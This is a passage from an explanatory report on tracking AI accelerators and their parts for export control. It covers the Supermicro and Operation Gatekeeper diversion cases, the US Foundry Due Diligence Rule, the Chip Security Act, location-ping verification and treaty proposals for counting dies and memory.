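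A performance threshold would work better than a product category. A threshold at the American limit of 4,800 would include the RTX 4090 but not the RTX 4090D, which NVIDIA designed to fall just below it. But most of the new entries would be cards in people's homes. Gamers would reasonably object to telling a government where they keep their computers, and inspectors would learn almost nothing from the answers.

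The registry could instead require an entry when somebody mounts a powerful GPU on a server board, which turns the card into an accelerator. Gamers would then not have to register their cards. But the duty would fall on the factory that rebuilds the card, so the rule would achieve little unless China enforced it. Retailers and distributors outside China could more easily report bulk sales. An order for 500 gaming cards rarely comes from a gamer, although a buyer could split it among several names.

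### The Supermicro prosecution

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing NVIDIA GPUs to China without a licence. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the indictment, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use.

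The Justice Department gives $2.5 billion as the value of the company's purchases. The only amount it specifically describes as diverted is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. News coverage, including *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026), usually gives $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted servers.

Neither figure comes with a number of servers. At $500,000 each, the low end of the US price for a server with eight B300s, $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 servers, with 40,000 GPUs in total. The indictment concerns H100s, H200s and B200s, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Servers with these older chips generally cost less, so there were probably more than 5,000.

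The prosecutors' allegation that matters most for a registry is that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical copies of the real product, where the company was supposedly storing its purchases. Some were on display in August 2025 for an audit by the manufacturer, and some of those allegedly reappeared for a US Commerce Department inspection in December. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker removing and attaching labels and serial-number stickers on the dummies and their boxes.

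The Justice Department does not say whether the stickers were taken from the real servers or copied. If they were taken, the servers in China no longer had visible numbers, and if they were copied, two machines had the same number. In either case, an inspector comparing stickers with a list would have found a match.

Other checks allegedly failed because insiders interfered with them. The manufacturer's compliance team put some shipments on hold as the orders grew, and prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space. Scannell reports an allegation that one auditor was off-site, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for, and received photos and videos of the staged servers instead of inspecting them.

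### The defendants' replies and the state of the case

Sun and Liaw both initially pleaded not guilty (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars of Nvidia*). On 8 October 2026 Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw still pleads not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea makes the prosecutors' account of the diversion more credible, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang knew.

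Supermicro is not a defendant and has called the alleged conduct a breach of its policies. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that an inquiry led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company dismissed some sales, technical support and business development staff. Liaw's trial is due in March 2027.

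An earlier company inquiry in 2024 reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion. Gerut notes that the alleged scheme was under way at the time. A review of so few transactions could easily have missed it, and even a larger one might have found nothing wrong with paperwork that named a real company at a real address.

### What an inspector with a registry could have done

A registry of finished units would have listed all these servers, with the Southeast Asian company as owner and its warehouses as their location. The entries would have been false from the day the servers left, but an inspector who read only the stickers would still have confirmed them.

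Switching on a few servers and asking each for a signed report would have exposed the dummies, which had no GPUs to produce one. The inspector should choose the servers at random and disconnect them from any network, so the reply can't come from a real GPU elsewhere. If a tenth of the servers were fake, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If nearly all were fake, checking one or two would be enough.

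Boxed servers in a warehouse are hard to test because an eight-GPU machine can draw about 10 kilowatts and needs enough power and cooling. The owner could provide a test bench, or the inspector could bring one for single modules. But keeping the servers in boxes should have raised questions in itself. Running 5,000 of them would take about 50 megawatts before cooling, a load that a power company would know about. A registrar could have asked for electricity bills, or why a company had left billions of dollars of fast-ageing hardware in storage.

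### Operation Gatekeeper

Labels allegedly made fake machines look real in the Supermicro case, but the network targeted in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly used them to disguise real GPUs. The US Justice Department announced the operation in December 2025, and prosecutors in Texas said the network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of a fictitious company, and the shipping papers misdescribed the goods. One businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty before the announcement, and two other men faced charges.

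A customs officer who looked up one of these labels in a registry would have found no entry, as with any product that doesn't need registration, so he would have needed another reason to open the box. If he had opened it, an electronic check would have identified the GPU despite its label.

### What the server board contributes

If labels are unreliable, a registry might track the server board itself, which is large, expensive and hard to do without. The board powers the accelerators and connects them to one another. Eight H100 modules can draw 5.6 kilowatts together. NVIDIA's NVLink moves up to 900 gigabytes a second in and out of each H100, about seven times as much as PCIe, the standard connection for graphics cards. On the eight-GPU board, this traffic runs through four switch chips that NVIDIA designs.

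Many electronics firms could design the power supply and the wiring. The boards for rebuilt RTX 4090s are evidence that Chinese factories can do this for graphics cards, which have no NVLink. A substitute for the eight-GPU server board is harder to make because it also needs NVIDIA's switch chips. Without them, the maker could wire four modules directly to each other, as NVIDIA does on its four-GPU boards, or settle for PCIe. There seems to be no public account of anyone producing a substitute eight-GPU board in quantity. Smugglers may not need one, since the H100 baseboards The Wire China described apparently came with GPUs attached.

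A substitute loses more performance the more often the GPUs have to exchange data. A model that fits on one GPU would run at nearly full speed on any board that supplied enough power. The loss is much greater for a model split across several GPUs, each of which computes part of every layer.

Suppose eight H100s share a model with 70 billion parameters and process 8,192 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads. If the GPUs reach half their rated speed, the arithmetic takes about 0.29 seconds. Each GPU must also send the others about 38 gigabytes of intermediate results. NVLink carries 450 gigabytes a second in each direction, so this takes 0.08 seconds. PCIe carries 64 gigabytes a second, so the same transfer takes 0.59 seconds.

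| Connection | Arithmetic | Exchange of results | Total | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink on the original board | 0.29 s | 0.08 s | 0.37 s | 100% |
| PCIe on a substitute board | 0.29 s | 0.59 s | 0.88 s | about 43% |

The example assumes the GPUs can't calculate and send data at the same time. Engineers could recover some of the lost speed by doing both at once or by dividing the model differently. Even without these changes, a buyer with no other source of H100s would probably accept 43% of normal speed.

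Registering server boards is therefore worthwhile only as a supplement. It would be cheap, since there is one board for every eight GPUs, and an order for spare boards without GPUs would be a useful warning that somebody had modules from elsewhere. But the lack of a board would only slow a diverter down, and a board's registry entry would not show where its GPUs had gone.

### Which identity survives

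The identity in the silicon is the only one that stays with the processor in all these cases.

| What happens | Label | Electronic serial number of the old board | Identity in the silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factory moves a GPU to a new board | Left behind | Left behind | Moves with the GPU |
| Somebody puts a label on a dummy server | Looks genuine | Absent | Absent |
| Somebody relabels a working GPU | False | Unchanged | Unchanged |

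The label still helps to find one server among thousands, but mismatched signing keys should count as a discrepancy even if the label is correct.

Gaming GPUs are a harder case because NVIDIA promotes its signed reports as a feature of data-centre products. NVIDIA's documentation for its command-line tool describes a GPU's UUID as permanent and unrelated to any label on the board. This suggests the UUID would stay the same after a rebuild, but it is unsigned, so altered software could report a false one.

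NVIDIA could give its most powerful gaming GPU packages a key that outsiders can check, and record each key at final test with the name of the first distributor. The registry would not need to record who bought the card. If an inspector later found the GPU on a server board, the inspector could use the key to identify that distributor.

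## The US rule that follows dies from the fab to the packaging house

A signing key in a finished GPU can't help trace a die that went missing before packaging. In January 2025, after TSMC's dies had reached Huawei through Sophgo, the United States introduced the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires foundries and packaging houses to establish what an advanced die will become before they ship it. The rule is the nearest working example of control that begins before an accelerator exists, although it licenses shipments and doesn't register dies.

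### Why BIS stopped relying on customers' figures

Foundries used to depend largely on their customers for a chip's performance figures. In October 2023 BIS told them to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, whatever the customer claimed about its speed. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that this warning wasn't enough because some chips with fewer transistors are fast enough to fall under the controls. A customer could also order a die just below the limit and have a packaging house build it into something faster. Foundries can't reliably catch these cases by studying the design file, because a contract may forbid it and the file may not make the chip's speed clear.

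Sophgo's die would probably have escaped the warning. NVIDIA's A100 has about 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres of TSMC's 7-nanometre silicon. At that density, a die of 666 square millimetres would have about 44 billion. Sophgo's die also apparently left TSMC without any memory attached.

BIS therefore based the new rule on facts that a customer can't easily misstate. A foundry knows which process it used to make a die, and it can work with the packaging house to determine how many transistors the finished package contains.

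### How the presumption works

The rule covers logic dies made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one. When a foundry or packaging house ships such a die, even to another company in the same country, it must presume that the die is a restricted AI chip for data centres. Unless it can overcome that presumption, it has to apply for a licence. The data-centre designation matters because some chips meant for other uses don't need a worldwide licence, according to ArentFox Schiff.

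The easiest way to overcome it is to have an approved or authorized designer. BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Alphabet. A designer that isn't on the list can still count as "authorized" if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or a country that BIS considers low-risk, has no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and agrees to give the foundry information for BIS. Either status means that the foundry can generally believe what the designer tells it about the chip, but doesn't allow anyone to sell AI chips to China.

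For other designers, the outcome depends on who packages the die. A foundry that packages its own dies outside China, or an approved packaging house, can attest to the number of transistors in the finished package. BIS initially approved 24 packaging companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC itself. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, so no one has to count the actual transistors.

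The package must then fall below a limit that depends on the date and on whether it contains HBM:

| Date of shipment | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

BIS's explanation of the rule doesn't mention 2028, though BIS presumably intends the 2027 limit to carry over. A package below the limit can still be a restricted chip if it is fast enough, but BIS considers this very unlikely.

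The presumption no longer applies once a chip is part of a server or another controlled computer. BIS expects it to matter mostly when a foundry ships to a designer or a packaging house, the part of the supply chain that a registry of finished units would miss.

### What the foundry reports

Foundries report to BIS every quarter, but only on dies they make for authorized designers. A report names the designer and includes a completed vetting form, the names of the products, their model numbers if known, and the quantity sold. The first report covered February to April 2025 and was due by the end of May. BIS assigned the reporting to foundries because few companies can make such dies, while many design or package them.

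The quantity sold is the closest thing to a die count that the rule requires. BIS doesn't specify whether to count dies, wafers or packages, and it doesn't require the reports to include lot or serial numbers. The reports also leave out approved designers. NVIDIA, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon are approved, so BIS receives no regular count of most of the world's AI dies.

Packaging houses don't have to file regular reports either. An approved house attests to what a package contains but doesn't have to account for every die it received. If it received 400,000 dies and falsely wrote off 5% as packaging failures, it would have 20,000 good dies to sell without contradicting its attestation. BIS could have asked packaging houses for a count like the one it requires under License Exception HBM.

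The stricter US chip rule of November 2026 added a separate monthly report on finished AI chips shipped to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the exporter must give the product, quantity, date, destination and the ultimate owners of the companies involved. This report is closer to a registry, but the listed details again don't include serial numbers.

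### A large AI die ordered through an intermediary

If the rule had existed in 2023, TSMC would have needed a licence to supply Sophgo. BIS doesn't approve or authorize designers headquartered in China, and Sophgo's die had too many transistors for TSMC or an approved packaging house to attest to a count below 30 billion.

Huawei might have had more success with an intermediary that was based in Taiwan or another eligible country and whose Chinese funding was hidden. The intermediary could have become authorized by agreeing to the reports, and the transistor limit would then not have applied. TSMC would still have had to complete the vetting form, which covers whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether any party is on a US sanctions or export-control list, and whether there are warning signs, such as a freight company as the final destination or a buyer who pays too much. The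 foundry has to resolve any worrying answer before going ahead, but a well-prepared shell company could give reassuring answers to every question.

It would have had more trouble with the quantities. If TSMC had made 2.9 million dies for the intermediary at a steady rate over the seven quarters before October 2024, each quarterly report would have shown about 400,000 dies. An official reading the reports would have had good reason to ask where the accelerators were, but the rule doesn't require anyone to compare the number of dies with the number of accelerators.

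### Small chiplets combined later

Designers increasingly build a large processor from several small dies, called chiplets. The rule's limit of 30 billion transistors applies to the total in the finished package rather than in each chiplet. At the A100's density, a chiplet of 100 square millimetres has about 6.6 billion transistors, so a package with four of them would stay below the limit and one with five would exceed it.

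The foundry therefore can't ship a chiplet freely just because it is small. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized and wants an unapproved company to do the packaging, the foundry has no acceptable attestation and needs a licence. This improves on a limit for individual dies, which a designer could avoid by splitting a large die into smaller ones.

But the reliability of an attestation depends on how well the dies are controlled afterwards. The 20,000 dies in the earlier example would be enough for 2,500 packages, each containing eight chiplets and 52 billion transistors. A designer could also spread its chiplets over several packages, each below the limit, and connect the packages on a circuit board. The connections would be slower, so this would suit some AI work better than others.

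### A weak processor packaged with HBM

The rule would probably not have stopped the packages in SemiAnalysis's allegation, which combined HBM2E with a cheap 16-nanometre die from Faraday, a Taiwanese designer. The die is just advanced enough for the presumption to apply, but a Taiwanese company can be an authorized designer. If Faraday was not one, the packaging house, SPIL, could have attested to the transistor count, because it belongs to ASE, which is on the approved list. A cheap die would almost certainly have far fewer than 30 billion transistors, so the attestation would have been true.

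HBM does not affect the outcome below 30 billion transistors, so whoever prepares the attestation would not have to explain why a slow processor needed so much memory. A smuggler could avoid even this paperwork by using a 28-nanometre die, which the rule does not cover.

The quarterly reports might help a little with a 16-nanometre die, because they would show an authorized designer buying many copies of a processor with no obvious customers, but not how much memory went into each package.

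### Doubts about whether the rule still applied

For about 18 months, it was unclear whether foundries needed a licence to send advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China. The worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in another January 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. A foundry could have concluded that it no longer had to do the checks.

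John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), warned BIS in a letter on 6 August 2026 that the more permissive reading could lead to another case like Sophgo's. BIS had already confirmed in May that the licence requirements for companies headquartered in China were still in effect, so the risk lay mainly with intermediaries elsewhere. Moolenaar suggested that BIS either issue similar guidance for foundries or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate licence requirement for foundries.

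BIS took the second course in November, so a stricter version of the Foundry Due Diligence Rule is in force in December 2026. The November rule is an interim final rule, which already applies while BIS is still accepting comments, in this case until January 2027.

### What changed in November 2026

The November rule took effect on the 19th. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that a low transistor count no longer overcomes the presumption for certain designers. The change affects unapproved and unauthorized designers located in China, in other countries on three US lists of concern, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It also affects designers whose ultimate parent company is in one of those places. Designers elsewhere can still rely on an attestation.

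| Order | Under the January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI die for a Chinese designer | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Large AI die for an authorized Taiwanese designer with a hidden Chinese owner | Can go ahead unless somebody discovers the owner | The same, while the designer remains authorized |
| Small 7-nanometre chip for a Chinese or Malaysian designer, packaged by the foundry | Can go ahead with an attestation | Needs a licence, unless BIS has approved the designer |
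| Weak 16-nanometre processor with HBM for an authorized Taiwanese designer | Can go ahead | Can go ahead |

BIS also set out a broad interpretation of an existing licence requirement for AI chips supplied "for" a company headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS maintains that the requirement has always covered orders in which the Chinese company is the indirect buyer, even if the goods go somewhere else. Delivering the dies to Taiwan is therefore no defence for a foundry, which still has to find out who the indirect buyer is.

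The "authorized" category is due to shrink. It was originally open to any eligible designer until 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer must have applied for approval, and its authorized status ends 180 days after the application. For a company that applies on 31 December 2026, this would be 29 June 2027. National Law Review's summary of the November rule mentions no change to the deadline.

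A shell company should find approval much harder to get. A committee of several US agencies considers the applicant's compliance record, its relationships with other companies and whether to inspect its premises. BIS expected the extra months to lead to about 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. If the committee is slow, honest designers could lose their authorized status while they wait.

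### Industry objections

The main complaint is that the rule affects far more than AI chips. Phones, televisions and cars also use chips made at 16 nanometres and below. A source told Nikkei Asia that the November changes would delay shipments to designers around the world and hurt start-ups in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The presumption at 16/14 nanometres dates from January 2025, although the article presents it as new. Under the November changes, some designers can no longer overcome the presumption with a low transistor count.

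*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the approved packaging houses as a "fast track" for orders from designers in third countries. BIS has now narrowed that route, so Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies could lose business. Holland & Knight says that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

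These objections seem fair where the chip is small and the foundry packages it. If TSMC makes and packages a television chip with five billion transistors, there is no outside packaging house to combine it with other dies. BIS could have kept attestations for such cases and set a much lower limit, perhaps 10 billion transistors. But foundries would then have had more borderline orders to check, and Chinese designers would have kept some access to advanced processes, which BIS evidently wanted to end.

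### Evidence of compliance and evasion

Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. He also asked BIS whether it had found any diversion caused by companies ignoring the rule, and there seems to be no public answer.

TSMC's response to the November changes suggests that it takes the rule seriously. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters report, cites two people who said that TSMC had halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below for customers without a licence. Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, but not with HBM or advanced packaging. That limit goes further than the presumption and would stop a Chinese designer from using TSMC for even a weak 28-nanometre processor with HBM. TSMC is also checking customers' owners, packaging companies and shipping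 routes more closely, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, Europe and the United States.

Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been able to use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify how they had been able to do so. The orders may have been legal, since the earlier version of the rule allowed Chinese designers to order chips below the transistor limit if the foundry or an approved house packaged them.

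SemiAnalysis's claim that Huawei was still getting TSMC chips through shell companies in September 2025 is more serious, because TSMC needs a licence to supply Huawei with chips of any transistor count. The claim concerns server processors and networking chips, many of which could easily pass the rule's transistor-count test. If it is true, vetting failed to identify the real customer, as it did when Huawei obtained its AI dies. But SemiAnalysis stated it as a belief, and no public teardown seems to support it. The claim also doesn't show that large AI dies have reached Huawei since the rule took effect.

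### Foundries outside the rule's reach

The rule works because TSMC, Samsung and Intel depend on American technology and have a great deal to lose by defying the US government. SMIC, China's leading foundry, may use enough American equipment for US rules to cover some of its chips, but it can make a die for Huawei and deliver it within China without asking BIS for permission, and US officials have no practical way to inspect the factory.

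On CSIS's 2025 figures, a quarter of SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity would give Huawei 960,000 working Ascend dies a year, enough for 480,000 two-die packages before packaging losses. No one would have to report these dies to BIS. Only Chinese inspectors, or foreign inspectors whom China agreed to admit, could check them against the accelerators that Huawei declared.

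## What chip-tracking bills and treaty proposals would register

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule makes foundries vet their customers, but it doesn't create a list of chips. American legislators have proposed such a list to stop exported GPUs from reaching China. Researchers have proposed others for the harder task of letting rival governments confirm that nobody is hiding the computing power for a forbidden AI project. The proposals differ over which objects they would register and when, which determines whether the records would show that a die or memory stack was missing.

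### Proposals from researchers

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, describes how governments could enforce rules about large training runs. Firmware in each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory, and an inspector would later compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the training. A developer could evade this by training on chips the inspector didn't know about, so Shavit also described a directory of chip owners and wanted governments to monitor the supply chain. The scheme requires finished accelerators, because the chips must be able to run firmware. A stockpile of loose dies would matter only as a possible source of chips missing from the directory.

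Convergence Analysis, a research group, worked out a registration policy for the United States in a report written before the 2024 election. Vendors would register high-end AI chips at manufacture, and owners would report each later transfer to BIS. The group mainly argued that enforcement would be simple at the start, because NVIDIA and AMD had more than 95% of the market and the government would need to deal with only two or three companies. Enforcement would be harder for transfers between two foreign companies, because the United States would have to drastically extend its rules on foreign-made goods, and the group expected allies to object. It also thought BIS had too little money to do the work without help from Congress.

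"Registration at manufacture" would require chip designers, not factories, to report the products they recognise as theirs. The two or three companies with this duty would not have included Sophgo or the cloud companies that design accelerators for their own data centres and rent out time on them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that governments would first locate the chips, then monitor them continuously with security cameras or an on-chip mechanism that reports location. For the first step, owners could declare their chips and let inspectors count them, or monitors could watch the fabrication plants. The paper favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites can increasingly train a model together and partly because few companies make the chips.

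Where a scheme starts monitoring largely determines whether it covers parts. A monitor at a fab sees dies before they are packaged, while an inspector counting accelerators in a data centre has no reason to ask about dies in a warehouse. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists factory inspections as a separate method from location tracking. Their purpose is to find out how many chips a plant makes, which would supply the production side of a material balance. The paper also considers customs data, but warns that a country could evade customs checks by making its chips at home or using older ones.

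*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start monitoring further upstream than the other proposals. It is a draft treaty by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. The treaty would ban the largest training runs, so a hidden stock of accelerators would be a serious breach. Monitors would follow new chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until they are in a declared facility, and would also watch HBM production. The draft also appears to count broken and surplus chips as chips until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. Under these rules, monitors would have observed both Samsung's memory and TSMC's dies before they reached Huawei's suppliers. They would not need a serial number for every HBM stack, though, because they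 could count and seal whole batches.

### What counts as a "covered integrated circuit product"

The Chip Security Act, which Republican congressman Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced in May 2025, is the proposal closest to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", a broad term that includes tracking software, on-site audits and written assurances from a trusted company.

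In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a version of the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. It defines a covered product as "a certain integrated circuit, computer, or other product" classified under export control number 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z or a related number, and adds "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) also used 3A090 and 4A090, so the committee's March version very probably did too.

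The bill never mentions dies, memory or spare parts, so their status depends on what its export-control classification numbers cover. Category 3A090 covers the restricted AI chips and, since BIS added its memory control there in December 2024, HBM. A loose HBM stack therefore seems to fall within the definition. The Commerce Secretary would have to limit the definition to items "designed or marketed for datacenter use", but a stack made for AI accelerators would meet that condition. The drafters may not have noticed this, since most of the bill is written for a device that somebody can install and operate. The phrase "a certain integrated circuit" might let the Secretary exclude memory.

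It is less clear whether Huizenga's bill covers a bare logic die. Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, BIS presumes that an advanced die belongs in 3A090 when a foundry ships it, and the same reading would bring the die under the bill. But the bill does not direct the Secretary to apply the security requirements to a company that fabricates chips unless the company also designs them. TSMC would therefore have no duty to secure the dies it makes for NVIDIA and other customers. Samsung and SK Hynix design the memory they make, so they couldn't rely on that exemption. Read literally, the bill covers memory better than logic, even though it is about processors.

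A slow processor packaged with restricted memory would probably escape if it passed the dominant-function test, because it would then not be in 3A090.

Among spare parts, the bill covers a replacement GPU module, because it contains a restricted chip, but not an empty server board, an interposer or a power supply. The bill also excludes network switch chips, probably including the NVLink switches that make an eight-GPU board hard to copy. It doesn't cover gaming cards as sold, because NVIDIA doesn't market them for data centres, but it arguably covers an RTX 4090 rebuilt for servers.

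Repair doesn't change a unit's classification, so a repaired H100 remains a covered product, and a dead one presumably does as well. The bill has no procedure for writing off a dead unit. The closest provision requires an American company that gives written assurances about its chips to keep secure control of their operation, repair and disposal, and to do the repairs itself or supervise them directly. A company that chose audits or tracking software instead would not have to meet this requirement, and the bill doesn't specify what proof of disposal would be enough.

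### The optional record

Huizenga's amendment would allow, but not require, the Secretary to keep a record of covered products, with the location and current user of each. The Secretary could also require anyone involved in their design, manufacture, sale or distribution to provide this information. Commerce could therefore ask TSMC about exported products, even though TSMC would not have to secure them. This power is the bill's best basis for counting dies, if a future Secretary wanted to do so.

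The record would begin at export because the amendment applies no requirement to products inside the United States. The GPUs in the Operation Gatekeeper case would therefore have had no entry while they were in American warehouses. The record would also leave out accelerators in American data centres and any that foreign companies make without American technology, so it couldn't serve as a complete list of the world's accelerators.

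Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the record was already optional in the committee's March version. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that it should be compulsory because a later treaty could use it to verify where chips are. Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move incriminating hardware before the auditor arrives, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. The alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case are good evidence for this.

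The bill's requirements have become weaker with each version. The original gave Commerce 180 days to require security mechanisms, and the March version extended that to a year. The March version required a rule making companies report chips whose location they can't confirm, but the June amendment only permits such a rule. If Commerce took all the time the March version allows, stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the bill became law.

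### The defence bill of December 2026

As of 3 December 2026, Congress had not settled the final defence bill or whether it would include the Chip Security Act. Congress passes a defence bill every year, which makes it a convenient way to pass other measures. *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that the Senate's version already contained several measures to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

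In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing, but he didn't give separate odds for the Chip Security Act. Support late in the year doesn't guarantee passage. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that the GAIN AI Act, a bill to put American buyers of AI chips first, was dropped from the previous year's defence bill in the final negotiations.

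### Why location signals miss loose parts

Most of the debate about the act concerns "ping-based" location verification. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

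maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves less, because ordinary network delays can also cause it.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this method with alternatives such as video inspections and inventory software. It recommends pings run from a central system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET expects pings to cost less than inspections as the number of chips grows, and thinks the system would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. But it warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings.

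The method can't find a loose part, such as a die in storage, because a reply requires power, a network connection and working firmware. A memory stack can't prove its identity to the server even in a running accelerator, because the GPU produces the reply. If a workshop replaced a registered GPU's memory with other stacks, the GPU would reply as before.

CSET recommends that a single organisation know the intended location of every chip, even after several changes of owner. That organisation would notice if a listed accelerator stopped replying to signals, but an inspector would have to go and find out whether it was switched off, broken, stolen or in pieces. An accelerator built in secret from diverted dies would never have been on the list, so nobody would send it a signal or expect a reply.

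Pings would have worked much better in the Supermicro case, because the real GPUs would have replied too slowly from China or not at all.

Better ways to identify chips don't solve the problem of loose parts. Scher and Thiergart worry that someone with physical access could extract a chip's private key and use it to fake the chip's location. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, raises the same concern and proposes recognising each GPU by small peculiarities of its hardware instead. It reports up to 100% accuracy in small tests. This method could expose a copied key, but the GPU would have to be running.

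The act also permits on-site audits, which can cover unpowered parts if an auditor knows to look for them. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit campaigning for the act, presents audits as the option for data centres with no outside network connection. But the amendment places the audits at the end user's approved site, while most loose dies and stacks belong to foundries, packaging houses and memory makers.

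### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA is a member, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, that the company could track its chips. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports this, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine.

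Foster has an obvious interest in the answer, but NVIDIA's later conduct supports him. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that at the end of November NVIDIA said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its chip-tracking technology. The company would be unlikely to require this if it thought the technology couldn't work. The association may still be right that tracking is untested at scale and that smaller chip companies would find it harder than NVIDIA.

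Huizenga's June amendment also addresses part of the objection. It would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a location mechanism that needs changes to the hardware. Commerce would first have to recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective, and it could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions applied.

Both sides of the chip-tracking debate are arguing about working GPUs. If tracking meant location pings, the objection that it is infeasible would be correct for HBM. A memory maker could comply only through audits, inventories or written assurances. These methods have some precedent, since License Exception HBM already requires exporters to count stacks.

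### The case for finished units and the case for the fab

Supporters of tracking finished units have a good practical argument. A finished accelerator has a serial number, a signing key, an owner whom a government can fine and an address that an inspector can visit. Two or three vendors sell most accelerators. A die does no computing until somebody packages it with memory and puts it in a server, so a registry that lists every finished unit doesn't need to record where the die was before. Registering parts earlier would mostly add entries for components of accelerators that the registry will list anyway.

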